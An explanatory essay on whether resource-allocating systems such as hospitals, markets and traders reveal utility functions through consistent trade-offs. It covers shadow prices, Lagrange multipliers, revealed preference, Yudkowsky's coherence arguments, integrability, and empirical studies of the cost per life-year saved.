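# Consistent trade-offs as implicit prices: whether resource-allocating systems reveal utility functions

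## The claim and the terms it uses

An implicit price, or shadow price, is the rate at which a system gives up one thing for another when it divides a limited resource among several uses. No money has to change hands, and nobody has to name a figure. A hospital that pays for every treatment below a certain cost per life saved, and turns down every treatment above it, behaves as if it had put a price on a life, even if its managers would strongly object to that description. A bacterium trades growth against movement when it splits its energy between growing and swimming toward food. A market does something similar on a larger scale when thousands of people swap grain for cloth at one going rate.

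Economists describe behaviour of this kind with a utility function, which assigns a number to each option such that the system takes the available option with the highest number. Researchers in agent foundations, a small field that studies what agents of all kinds have in common, use the same tool for systems that don't resemble shoppers. If a cell, a hospital or a market trades its resources at steady rates, does it have a utility function? If so, can an observer learn from that function what the system wants?

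Saying that resource-allocating systems reveal utility functions can conflate three claims. The price claim is that a system that wastes nothing trades things off against each other at definite rates, which an observer can in principle infer from its behavior. The utility claim is that these rates fit a single utility function across all the situations the system meets. The goal claim is that maximizing this function is the system's goal.

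Each of these claims needs more support than the one before. Suppose a family spends its whole food budget on bread and cheese. One week's basket can suggest the rate at which the family trades bread for cheese. The utility claim needs several baskets, because only a conflict between baskets can refute it. If the family buys mostly cheese one week and mostly bread the next, with the same budget and prices, it may have wasted nothing in either week, but no ranking can put each basket above the other. (The family might consider the two equal, but then the ranking explains neither purchase.) The goal claim needs a different kind of evidence. Even if a utility function fit years of purchases perfectly, it would not show why the family made them. The family might buy cheese because it loves cheese, for example, or because it is following a doctor's orders.

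### Waste and rates of exchange

A resource is something limited that can serve several ends, so that using it for one leaves less for the others. An hour in an operating theatre is a resource, but the multiplication table isn't, because any number of people can use it at once. The opportunity cost of using a resource is the best alternative the user gives up. If a hospital uses the hour for a hip replacement, the opportunity cost is the two cataract operations it could have done instead, whatever amount its accounts record.

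The rate at which someone will trade one good for another usually depends on how much of each they have. Someone with ten loaves and no cheese might trade a whole loaf for a thin slice of cheese, but someone with only one loaf probably would not. Economists therefore compare small changes from a given starting point, which they call changes at the margin. The marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one good that just makes up for losing a small unit of another, given present holdings. If forty grams of cheese just make up for a lost slice of bread, the rate is forty grams of cheese per slice of bread.

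The rates in the opening question are "steady" if the same circumstances produce the same rate and if, at any one moment, the rate is the same for every use of the resource. Steady rates can still change with circumstances. A hiker who will pay more for water in a desert than beside a river is not being inconsistent.

An allocation is Pareto efficient when no feasible alternative gives more of one valued thing without giving less of another. A baker's allocation is not Pareto efficient if the same flour and oven time could produce two more loaves without reducing the number of rolls. A choice or plan is dominated when another available one is at least as good in every valued respect and better in at least one. For example, a shopper makes a dominated choice by paying more for a kettle than the shop next door charges for the same one.

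Both definitions depend heavily on the word "valued". If the baker also values an idle afternoon, the baker may have traded the missing loaves for it, in which case nothing was wasted. Calling a system efficient assumes a list of things that count, and the price claim can be no more reliable than that list.

### Rankings and the numbers that describe them

A preference ordering ranks options from better to worse, allowing ties. Someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, and therefore tea above water, has a preference ordering over the three drinks. Theorists normally require the ordering to be complete, which means that in any pair of options, at least one is at least as good as the other. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences points out that people in everyday life often lack complete preferences and do not need them. A diner who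 knows which of five dishes is best can order without ranking the other four.

An ordinal utility function turns such a ranking into numbers that preserve only its order. If tea scores 3, coffee 2 and water 1, the drinker takes tea when there is tea, and coffee when the tea has run out. Scores of 900, 7 and −4 describe the same choices, as do any other numbers in the same order. The textbook chapter *Rationality, preferences, and utility theory* gives a simple model of choice in which constraints rule out some options and the agent takes the highest-ranked one left. The sizes of the numbers don't affect the choice, so it is meaningless to say that tea gives this drinker "one unit more" than coffee.

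Unlike utilities, implicit prices do not change when the utility numbers are rescaled, because they are quantities of goods, such as the amount of cheese that makes up for a lost slice of bread.

Choices among gambles depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, not only on their order. For example, whether to swap a guaranteed coffee for a coin toss between tea and water depends on how far apart the utilities of the three drinks are. The only rescalings that preserve such choices are multiplying every utility by the same positive factor and adding the same amount to each. Much of the economics of consumer choice doesn't need gambles, but most of the arguments in agent foundations do, so a result about ordinal utility does not automatically apply to them.

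Not every ranking can be represented by a utility function, either. Suppose a buyer always takes the heavier of two diamonds and looks at clarity only when they weigh exactly the same. The buyer's ranking is complete and contains no contradiction. But no gain in clarity makes up for even the smallest loss of weight, so the buyer has no finite rate of exchange between the two. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because they work like the order of words in a dictionary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent them when both quantities vary continuously. Getting from a ranking to a utility function therefore requires a further assumption, roughly that tiny changes in the options never produce sudden jumps in the ranking.

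### Fitting behaviour and having a goal

An as-if representation is a description that fits a system's behaviour, whether or not the system contains or computes what the description mentions. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1970) described a ball rolling down Galileo's inclined plane "as if to minimize" a mathematical quantity. Physicists find this description useful, but Samuelson added that no one will be tempted to think a falling apple or a wandering planet consciously deliberates.

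His comparison of mirrors and water shows how such descriptions can be useful. Two rules explain reflection in a mirror equally well: light leaves at the angle at which it arrived, and light takes the quickest path. Legs look bent in a bath because light travels more slowly in water than in air, and a physicist can calculate that bend from the quickest-path rule but not from the mirror rule. The as-if description therefore applies beyond the case that first suggested it, even though light doesn't want to arrive early.

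This makes the goal claim harder to establish than it may look. A utility function is justified as a description if it predicts a system's next choice, but a function can predict the path of light in the same way, so having a goal must take more than being predictable in new circumstances. Philosophers disagree about what else it takes, and even about what economists mean by a preference. According to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think economists mean the everyday notion of a state of mind, while others think they mean a separate theoretical concept.

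### Samuelson's shoppers and Yudkowsky's agents

The first economists to build their theory on utility were sure it was a state of mind. William Stanley Jevons and Francis Edgeworth, writing in the 1870s and 1880s, took it to be pleasure, which Edgeworth held was measurable. Muramatsu, in *The death and resurrection of 'economics with psychology'*, traces how later economists moved away from this view. Nobody had an instrument for measuring pleasure, and psychologists were ridiculing the idea that people act by calculating pleasures and pains. Around 1900, Pareto kept the idea that people can rank pleasures but stopped treating pleasure as a quantity, asking in a letter who could say that one pleasure was double another. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen replaced the extra satisfaction from one more unit of a good with the marginal rate of substitution.

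Four years later, Samuelson's *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938) applied the reformers' criticism to their own theory. If nobody can know by introspection how utility behaves, many will argue that nobody can know how marginal rates of substitution behave either. Samuelson proposed to start from what people buy at given prices and incomes, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Someone who chooses A when B is available reveals a preference for A over B. The core requirement, as Hands formulates it in *The Road to Rationalization*, is that this person should then choose B only when A is not available.

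Samuelson recalled in his Nobel lecture that the idea came to him while arguing with one of his teachers, when he saw that two observed purchases could be enough to refute the hypothesis that a consumer maximizes ordinal utility. He wanted a testable hypothesis. Defenders of utility had been arguing in a circle, claiming that people act to maximize their utility and that whatever they do must have maximized it. If utility is removed from that argument, he said, all that remains is that "people do what they do". Later economists extended the test to any number of purchases. The condition those purchases must meet is now called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the results that followed.

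The utility claim draws heavily on Samuelson's revealed preference programme, but the goal claim can use very little of it, because in 1938 Samuelson was trying to leave states of mind out of the theory altogether. Most economists did not go that far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a psychological reading of preferences, as rankings that people actually hold, now seems to dominate, and Samuelson himself may have changed his mind. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, finds that the name covers several sharply different theories. So the term "revealed preference" alone does not show whether an author is talking about purchases or about minds.

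Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, extended the reasoning from consumers to agents in general. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) asked why anyone should expect a decision maker, human or artificial, to fit the mathematics of utility, and whether the formalism was only an academic habit. He answers that inconsistent trade-offs waste resources. For example, a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows must behave as if he traded dollars for lives at a consistent price. More generally, if an agent does as well as it can at anything, an observer must be able to view it as giving consistent relative weights to all the things it is trying to get. Yudkowsky calls such results coherence theorems. Critics dispute whether any result deserves the name, and he concedes in a footnote that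 his own demonstrations are intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist, and that no mathematician would accept them as proofs.

His claim does not require the administrator to have a price in mind or to care about money for its own sake. A dollar matters to the administrator only because he could spend it on saving someone else. Coherence does not dictate what an agent should value, and utility is not an additional goal that replaces what the agent already wanted.

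Yudkowsky is bolder about the utility claim. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he suggests that a powerful machine intelligence might fall short of it only in ways that people cannot detect, in which case it may make sense for them to think of the machine as if it had a coherent ordering. This is an as-if representation in the strict sense, and it depends on the observer's limits as well as on the machine.

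Samuelson and Yudkowsky also start from different information. Samuelson's consumer faces posted prices, and the economist infers a ranking from the purchases. Nobody posts a price for a life in the administrator's hospital or for growth in a bacterium, so the observer has to infer the price too, from the absence of waste. The price claim therefore needs its own argument before anyone can ask about utility.

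## How an efficient allocation implies a price

In a psychology experiment published in 2000, participants imagined a hospital administrator, Robert, who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Most of them were angry at him for even considering the question. But better equipment saves lives too, so Robert cannot avoid the comparison by refusing to think about it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky gives him a budget of $100 million and a long list of options. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100 lives, or $100 per life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, or about $33,000 per life. The boy's liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life.

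Suppose Robert counts every life equally, wants only to save as many as he can, and doesn't care about money. If no other use of his budget would save more lives, his choices must have a cut-off price per life.

To see why, imagine that his choices had no cut-off. Robert would then be funding some option that costs more per life than an option he has turned down. He might be paying for the transplant while turning down ten more dialysis machines, for example. By moving the $1,000,000 to the machines, he would lose one life and save thirty. The same argument works for any two costs. If the funded option costs c dollars per life and the rejected one costs d, where d is smaller, then moving m dollars loses m/c lives and saves m/d, which is more. So if Robert cannot do better by moving money, the most expensive life he pays for costs no more than the cheapest life he passes up, and any figure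 between the two will serve as his price. (The proof assumes that he can move money in whatever amounts he likes, which large projects do not always allow.)

An efficient allocation implies a price only when different uses compete for the money. Stuart, Fraser-Hurt and colleagues (2022), in *How to do (or not to do)… health resource allocations*, describe a clinic manager who can spend up to $150 on each patient with osteoarthritis. In their example, hand exercises at $32 a patient produce more health than joint-protection classes at $92, and more than both together at $122. The best plan therefore leaves $118 per patient unspent. An extra dollar would buy no more health, so the manager's choice implies no finite dollar price for health.

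Even when uses do compete, the proof does not guarantee a single price. If Robert accepts every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no option falls in between, then any price between those two figures fits his choices equally well. An observer could narrow the range only by seeing whether he accepts an option inside it.

Such gaps can be wide in practice. In *Value of a Life*, Graham and Vaupel (1981) compared the costs and benefits of 57 lifesaving programs and found that, within a broad range, the value put on averting a death usually did not change which policies the analysis favored. An official can therefore often choose a policy without knowing what value to use, but an observer often can't infer from that choice which value in the range the official placed on averting a death.

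*Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, gives a more optimistic account of inferring a price from an agency's decisions. It treats regulations as implying a value for life even when the agency refused to state one. An observer can find that value by comparing a regulation's cost with the number of lives it would save. But by the argument above, one adopted regulation gives only a lower bound. An agency that adopts a rule costing $2 million per life saved might also have adopted one costing $5 million. An upper bound has to come from the rules it rejected, and both bounds assume that saving lives was the agency's only aim.

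### Equal returns at the margin

Robert's options so far have been items on a list, but many programs can take a little more money or a little less. Let x₁ be the money that goes to the first program and f₁(x₁) the number of lives it saves with that money, and similarly for the others. Robert's problem is to maximize

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = B,

where B is the budget. The marginal return of a program is the number of lives it would save per unit of money if it received slightly more. If one program had a higher marginal return than another that was also receiving money, Robert could save more lives by moving a little money from the second to the first. At the best allocation, then, every funded program has the same marginal return. Mathematicians write this common rate as λ and call it a Lagrange multiplier.

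The standard way to find λ is to build the budget into the quantity that Robert maximizes:

L = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) − λ(x₁ + … + xₙ − B).

The last term works like a charge of λ lives for every unit of money a program uses. Setting ∂L/∂xᵢ = 0 gives fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every funded program. An unfunded program's marginal return is at most λ.

Suppose 100 units of money are to be divided between two programs, which save 6√x₁ and 8√x₂ lives when they receive x₁ and x₂ units. Their marginal returns are 3/√x₁ and 4/√x₂. These are equal when x₂ is 16/9 of x₁, so the first program should get 36 units and the second 64.

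| Money for each program | Lives saved by each | Total lives | Marginal returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 42.4 and 56.6 | 99.0 | 0.42 and 0.57 |
| 36 and 64 | 36 and 64 | 100 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 20 and 80 | 26.8 and 71.6 | 98.4 | 0.67 and 0.45 |

At the best split, λ is 0.5 lives per unit of money, so the implicit price is 2 units of money per life. An even split saves about 99 lives instead of 100 and has no single price, because the last life saved costs about 2.4 units in the first program and 1.8 in the second.

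At the best split, 100 units save 100 lives, so the average cost of a life is 1 unit. The implicit price is 2 units because it is the cost of the last life saved in each program, and the first lives cost less. Dividing the hospital's budget by the number of lives saved would therefore give only half the implicit price.

The price also depends on the hospital's budget. With a budget of B, the best split saves 10√B lives, so a budget of 400 saves 200 lives and raises the implicit price from 2 units to 4. The price rises because Robert has used up the cheaper ways to save lives, not because he values life more. So a hospital with a higher implicit price than another doesn't necessarily care more about its patients.

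*Optimal allocation of antenatal and young child nutrition interventions* models nutrition programs in Ethiopia and shows how this could happen in stages. At small budgets, the best plan spends everything on micronutrient supplements until they reach as many people as possible. Further money goes to treating severe acute malnutrition. Once the annual budget passes $50 million, the plan starts to add treatment for moderate malnutrition and then other programs. At about $268 million a year, the most effective programs have reached everyone they can.

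If every program has diminishing returns, as the square roots do, an allocation with equal marginal returns is the best one. Otherwise it may not be. Suppose that two programs each save x² lives with x units of money, so that each additional unit does more good than the last, and that there are 10 units to divide. An even split gives both programs the same marginal return but saves only 50 lives, the fewest possible if the whole budget is spent. Giving everything to one program saves 100.

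The formula also assumes that programs do not affect each other, because it counts the lives each one saves separately and adds them up. The osteoarthritis clinic breaks this assumption, since patients got less out of the joint-protection classes when the clinic added hand exercises. Stuart and colleagues therefore write the health of the population as one function of all the budgets together. The marginal rule still holds, so at the best allocation an extra dollar does equal good in every funded program. But a program no longer has its own cost per life, because its effect depends on what else the clinic is doing. They point out that hand exercises would not look cost-effective to someone who assumed the clinic would run the joint-protection classes anyway.

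Computer algorithms can find such allocations by repeating the step used in the proofs. Stuart and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for a disease program that has $10 million. If all of it went to treatment, there would be 2,250 cases. Moving $1 million to prevention would reduce this to 2,200, and an even split would reduce it to 1,900. Moving more money to prevention after that would increase the number of cases, so the search stops.

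### Trades among several goods

The argument so far assumes that Robert counts all lives equally. If he would let five grandparents die to save one ten-year-old, he does not simply want to save as many lives as possible, so counting lives cannot show that he is being wasteful. Yudkowsky therefore looks for a loss that does not depend on how Robert weighs the two groups, such as saving fewer of one group and no more of the other, and illustrates it with an example about fruit.

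Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing.

No single price for oranges would justify all her trades. If an orange is worth p apples to her, the first trade is worth making only if p is at least 4, the second only if p is at most 2, and the third only if p is at most 3. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for less, which is why no price fits and why she lost apples.

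The mathematical result behind this is a theorem of alternatives, which means that exactly one of two conditions holds. We can write each trade as a list of gains and losses, so Alice's first trade is −8 apples and +2 oranges. Then either there are positive prices at which none of her trades loses value, or she could combine her trades in some amounts and lose some of one good without gaining any of another.

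With two goods, the proof is short. Each trade in which Alice buys oranges sets a minimum for p, and each trade in which she sells them sets a maximum. If no minimum is above any maximum, some price fits all the trades. If a minimum is above a maximum, she can combine those two trades in proportions that leave her with the same number of oranges but fewer apples. For example, she would lose 4 apples if she made her first trade once and her second trade twice. With more than two goods, the proof replaces the minimums and maximums with a plane that separates the results of all combinations of trades from the outright losses.

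Choices among many kinds of fruit can pass the same test. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who will trade 4 strawberries for a plum but will not trade 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple. Both decisions make sense if a strawberry is worth 0.1 apples to her, a plum 0.5 and an orange 2. In the first trade she gives up 0.4 apples' worth of fruit for 0.5, and in the second she would give up 4 for 3.

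Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, prove a version of the theorem for gambles. States of the world replace the fruits, and the money the gambler would win or lose in each state replaces the quantities. Either an opponent can combine gambles that the gambler accepts into one that loses money whatever happens, or there are probabilities for the states at which no accepted gamble has a negative expected value. Some of those probabilities may be zero. In the fruit version, a zero probability corresponds to a zero price, so Alice could throw apples away as long as an observer was willing to price them at zero. To get prices that are all positive, the observer has to count it as waste when she loses some of one good and gains nothing, even if her other holdings don't shrink.

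Both versions assume that the trades can be scaled and combined. If Alice accepts a trade, she must also accept a fraction of it, and if she accepts two trades separately, she must accept them together. Yudkowsky's wording depends on this assumption because he claims that if no prices fit Alice's trades, another strategy would have left her with more of every fruit. Keeping her original fruit would have left her with more apples but not more oranges. To get more of both, she could have made a quarter of her first trade and stopped, ending with 6 apples and 1.5 oranges.

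Nau and McCardle defend the assumption only for small transactions, where one purchase hardly changes what the buyer will pay for the next. They quote the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who called the additivity of prices "the foundation of the whole treatment" of subjective probability. For larger trades the assumption is often false, because rates of exchange change with holdings. Someone who would give 4 apples for an orange might refuse to give 40 apples for 10 oranges. The theorem therefore supports a claim about marginal prices, and a large trade can look inconsistent with those prices without being a mistake.

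They also allow for a gap between the most someone will give for a thing and the least they will accept for it. If Alice buys oranges for up to 2 apples each and sells them for no less than 4, any price between 2 and 4 apples is consistent with her trades. There is the same kind of gap between the lives Robert pays for and the lives he passes up.

### Efficient choices that no price explains

The options themselves can also make scaling and combining impossible. Suppose Robert must choose one of three plans. The first saves ten children, the second saves ten adults, and the third saves four of each. The third plan is Pareto efficient, because either of the others would save fewer people from one of the groups. But no fixed positive prices would lead him to choose it. If saving a child is worth p and saving an adult is worth q, the third plan is worth 4p + 4q. The better of the other two is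 worth at least the average of 10p and 10q, which is 5p + 5q.

Yudkowsky claims that either an observer can find a consistent relative value for Robert's young and old patients, or Robert could rearrange his spending to save more of one group without losing any of the other. Neither is true of an administrator who chooses (4,4) from this list.

A utility function can still represent Robert's choice. Let x be the number of children saved and y the number of adults, and let a plan's utility be min(x,y), the smaller of the two. The third plan scores 4 and the others score 0. This function would suit an administrator who judges every plan by how the worse-off group fares. So a system can have a utility function even if its choices imply no fixed price.

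The price comes back if Robert can mix the plans. If he can carry out half of the first and half of the second, he will save five children and five adults, and (4,4) is no longer efficient. With children and adults at equal prices, (5,5) is worth as much as anything else he could do. (It is worth no more than (10,0), however, so the prices allow his choice without explaining why he made it.)

A set of possibilities is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. When the feasible set is convex, each efficient option has supporting prices, which are prices at which no feasible option is worth more than that one. None of these prices is negative, though some may be zero. On a graph with children saved on one axis and adults saved on the other, if the outer edge of the feasible region bulges outward, a straight line can touch it at any efficient point without cutting through the region.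 The slope of that line gives the relative price. The plan (4,4) sits in a dent between the two extremes, where no such line can touch it.

Robert can mix some plans but not others. He may be able to run one plan in half of the hospital's wards and another in the rest, but he can't half-build two operating theatres and expect either to work. Tossing a coin to choose between plans would not necessarily help. It saves five children and five adults on average, but any single toss saves ten of one group and none of the other, so an administrator who cares about the worse-off group in the actual outcome has no reason to accept it.

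Large all-or-nothing options can make Robert's choices seem inconsistent with a single price, even when he counts every life equally. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an option would save 100,000 lives for $200 million, which is only $2,000 a life, but Robert can't buy it because he has $100 million. In another, he has $4 million left and may have to save 8 lives with it because he can't afford the $5 million option that would save 15. Yudkowsky concludes that Robert is still behaving like someone with a consistent price, who buys the best options he can afford.

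An efficient allocation doesn't always imply a cut-off price. Suppose Robert has $10 million and three options. One costs $6 million and saves 12 lives, at $500,000 each. The other two cost $5 million apiece and save 9 lives each, at about $556,000 per life. If he first funds the option with the lowest cost per life, he saves 12 people and can't afford either of the others. He saves the most lives, 18, by funding the other two instead. He then pays about $556,000 per life while turning down a chance to save lives at $500,000 each, so no cut-off price can describe his best plan.

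If Robert could fund options in part, he would pay for all of the first option and four-fifths of one of the others, saving the equivalent of 19.2 lives with a clear cut-off of about $556,000 per life. Filling a budget in order of cost per life leaves at most one option partly funded, so the most he can lose by being unable to split options is the number of lives that one option would have saved. This hardly matters for a hospital that makes thousands of small purchases, but it can determine the whole plan for one deciding which of three buildings to put up.

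### What life-saving measures have cost

Robert is assumed to be consistent, but real institutions may not be. In 1992, the White House's Office of Management and Budget published a table of 50 regulations ranked by their cost per life saved, which ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to billions. A few years later, the policy researchers Tammy Tengs and John Graham tried to estimate how many people were dying because of such differences.

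*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected published estimates of the cost of saving a year of life in the United States through 587 measures, from vaccinations to limits on benzene. Tengs and Graham took the 185 measures for which they had national data and asked experts how fully each was in force. They then calculated what the same money could do if it went to the cheapest life-years first. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) reports the result as 60,200 more lives saved every year. Alternatively, the country could save the same number of lives as before for $31.1 billion a year less.

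Tengs gave the details in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for NCPA, an American think tank. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, and the best use of the same money would have saved 1,230,000. (The possible saving of $31.1 billion is larger than the total cost, presumably because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more money than they cost.) The cut-off price at this best allocation would be about $600,000 per life-year. As in the example with square roots, this marginal price is far above the average cost, which would be about $17,000.

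Tengs found no relationship between a measure's cost per life-year saved and how widely the country used it. Screening newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per life-year but reached only 80 percent of black newborns. She reported that controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per life-year and were fully in force. She calculated that moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening program would add 192 years of life. By her figures, the people near the plants would lose about three days of life in total.

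A smaller exercise in the same report illustrates how the cut-off works. Ten of the measures together cost $210 million a year and saved 7,645 life-years. Tengs asked what the same money would achieve under four different rules.

| Rule for spending the $210 million | Life-years saved |
|---|---|
| Actual pattern | 7,645 |
| Measures that save the most life-years first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest programs first | 8,367 |
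| Measures affecting the most people first | 8,999 |
| Lowest cost per life-year first | 9,325 |

Under the last rule, the money pays in full for the three programs that cost less per life-year than heart transplants, for 61 percent of the transplants that patients need, and for nothing that costs more per life-year. The implicit price of a life-year is therefore the cost of gaining one through a transplant, about $158,000.

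Heinzerling, a law professor, objected that much of the money Tengs and Graham reallocated had never been spent. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs replied that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as entirely unimplemented, and that, according to the experts, controls the agency never issued might still have been in partial use. Heinzerling calculated that the study must then have treated at least 59 unissued rules as at least partly in force, and she thought it very unlikely that companies were paying for such expensive controls voluntarily. The study also listed some measures more than once with different costs. For example, controls on arsenic from glass plants appeared in the original collection at both $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year.

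These are serious problems for the figure of 60,200 lives. But they don't show that American spending had a single price per life-year, because some of the differences in cost have nothing to do with environmental rules. Hospitals were actually performing heart transplants at $158,000 per life-year, while a fifth of black newborns went without a screening test that cost $236 per life-year. At those figures, moving $45,000 from transplants to screening would have gained about 190 years of life and lost about three and a half months.

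Heinzerling's other objections concern what counts as a benefit. The study left out nonfatal illness and damage to ecosystems, and it counted life-years, so saving an old person counted for less than saving a young one. It also discounted future benefits by 5 percent a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. A country that valued rivers as well as life-years might have had good reason to pay for some of the controls that looked wasteful. But showing that its spending was consistent would still require finding one set of prices for rivers, illnesses and life-years that fits all of that spending.

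Tengs took society's point of view and did not separate public from private spending. Robert can move money from transplants to dialysis because both come out of his budget, but no official had a budget that covered both the phosphorus companies' filters and the newborns' blood tests. The study is good evidence that the United States as a whole did not behave like Robert, though it doesn't show that any particular person or agency was inconsistent.

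More recent figures also vary widely. Ackley, Dunn, Dwibedi and colleagues, in *The Value of Healthcare in the United States*, estimate that between 1996 and 2016 a year of healthy life cost $9,315 to gain in the treatment of HIV/AIDS and $63,184 in the treatment of heart disease. These are average costs, so the difference would be compatible with an efficient allocation if the next dollar did equal good for both groups of patients.

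A wide spread in cost-effectiveness among the available options does not prove waste. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions differ in effectiveness* (2023) cites World Health Organization data in which the median health measure averts 7 years' worth of death and disability per 1,000 international dollars, while the best 2.5 percent avert 670 on average. A perfectly efficient health service could face these options, and it would fund the best ones first and stop when its money ran out.

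To find a price at the margin, researchers have to estimate how much health the last dollar bought. *A Health Opportunity Cost Threshold for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in the United States* (Vanness, Lomas and Ahn, 2020) does this by simulating how much health people lose when health care spending rises. Insurers pass the cost on through higher premiums, some people drop their insurance, and some of those people become ill or die. The simulation gives a rate of exchange between spending and health, even though nobody decides to give up these people's health for a new treatment.

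England offers a better test of the single price, because the National Health Service (NHS) pays for most treatment from one public budget. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on new treatments. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (Zamora and Towse, 2023) reviews the evidence on NICE's threshold, which was then £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by its quality. Other researchers had estimated the cost of a QALY in existing NHS services, most famously at £12,936. If that is right, the NHS has two prices for a QALY, and each time it takes £30,000 from existing services to gain one QALY from a new drug, it gives up more than two. Some of these researchers concluded that NICE's guidance was probably doing more harm than good.

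Zamora and Towse think the evidence is too uncertain for that conclusion. The estimates come from comparing spending and death rates across 152 local areas. Researchers had usable death rates for only 11 of the 23 areas of medicine, and they had to make assumptions about the others, about how long the benefits of spending last, and about how to convert deaths into QALYs. Several plausible sets of assumptions would put the price within NICE's range, in which case the NHS might have only one price. The estimate of £12,936 also depends on how the researchers allocated spending that their model didn't account for. Without that adjustment, it would have been £18,317.

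## When prices fit one utility function, and how choices are tested

If the NHS pays two different prices for a QALY in the same year, it gets less health than it could have. But it may lose nothing by paying a different price in ten years' time, because implicit prices normally change with what a system already has. So the utility claim requires prices to change as a single utility function would make them change, not to stay constant.

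Suppose a family has x loaves and y cheeses, and a utility function U(x, y) that is smooth, meaning that it has a definite slope in each direction. The slope ∂U/∂x is the extra utility per loaf from a little more bread, and ∂U/∂y is the extra utility per cheese from a little more cheese. If the family gives up a small amount of bread, dx, for a small amount of cheese, dy, it loses about (∂U/∂x)dx and gains about (∂U/∂y)dy. These cancel out when

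dy/dx = (∂U/∂x) / (∂U/∂y).

This is the marginal rate of substitution, so the implicit price of bread in cheese is a ratio of slopes.

If U = xy, for example, the slopes are y and x, and a loaf is worth y/x cheeses. With 10 loaves and 2 cheeses, the family values a loaf at a fifth of a cheese. With 2 loaves and 10 cheeses, it values a loaf at 5 cheeses. The price is now 25 times as high, but the utility function is the same.

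### From prices back to a utility function

An observer has to reason in the opposite direction, from implicit prices to a utility function. If the observer knows a system's implicit prices at every possible combination of holdings, the integrability problem is whether there is always a utility function whose slopes have those ratios. Economists use this name because recovering a function from its slopes is a kind of integration. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, approaches the problem through the history of economics. Before the 1870s, economists assumed that consumers had their own rates of exchange and traded until those rates matched the market's. Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras then put a utility function behind the rates, and Hosoya asks what this added.

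With two goods, an observer can build a utility function from the family's prices alone. At each point on a graph of bread against cheese, the price gives the direction in which the family can move without gaining or losing. Following these directions traces a curve, and different curves never cross. The observer can therefore number the curves, with higher numbers for those further from the origin, and use the numbers as a utility function. Hosoya proves that this works wherever the family has some of both goods, not just near one starting point, provided that the prices don't change too abruptly.

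With three goods, prices may not fit any single utility function. Suppose a trader holds lamps, jars of oil and coins. The trader values a lamp at as many coins as there are jars in stock, which seems sensible because a lamp is more useful to someone with plenty of oil. But the trader values a jar at one coin however many lamps are in stock. If x, y and z are the numbers of lamps, jars and coins, the values of the three goods are in the ratio y : 1 : 1. The trader starts with 2 lamps, 1 jar and 5 coins.

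| Trade | Price in coins | Lamps | Jars | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Sells a lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Buys a jar | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Buys a lamp | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sells a jar | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The trader made every trade at their own price, yet lost a coin and gained nothing. No utility function can produce these prices. A trade at one's own price leaves utility unchanged, so the function would have to assign the first and last rows the same number, even though the first has an extra coin. A customer could offer a tenth of a coin more than the trader's price each time, so that every trade looked like a gain to the trader, and still end up 0.6 coins ahead.

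If the trader makes the four trades in reverse, the trader gains one coin. So the trader won't necessarily lose, but someone who can choose the order of the trades can guarantee a loss. According to Hosoya, Samuelson called such a consumer "easily cheated" in 1950. Pareto had earlier tried to build a theory of consumers of this kind, and connected the problem with the order in which people consume things.

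The trader's mistake is an asymmetry. Having more oil makes lamps more valuable, but having more lamps doesn't make oil more valuable. Let p be the price of a lamp in coins and q the price of a jar. A utility function can exist only if

∂p/∂y − q ∂p/∂z = ∂q/∂x − p ∂q/∂z.

The left side is how fast the price of lamps rises as the trader buys oil and pays for it, and the right side is the same rate with lamps and oil swapped. For this trader, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. If the trader valued a jar at as many coins as there were lamps in stock, both sides would be 1, and the function U = xy + z would produce all the prices. The trader would then sell the jar in the last row for 2 coins instead of 1 and finish with the original 5.

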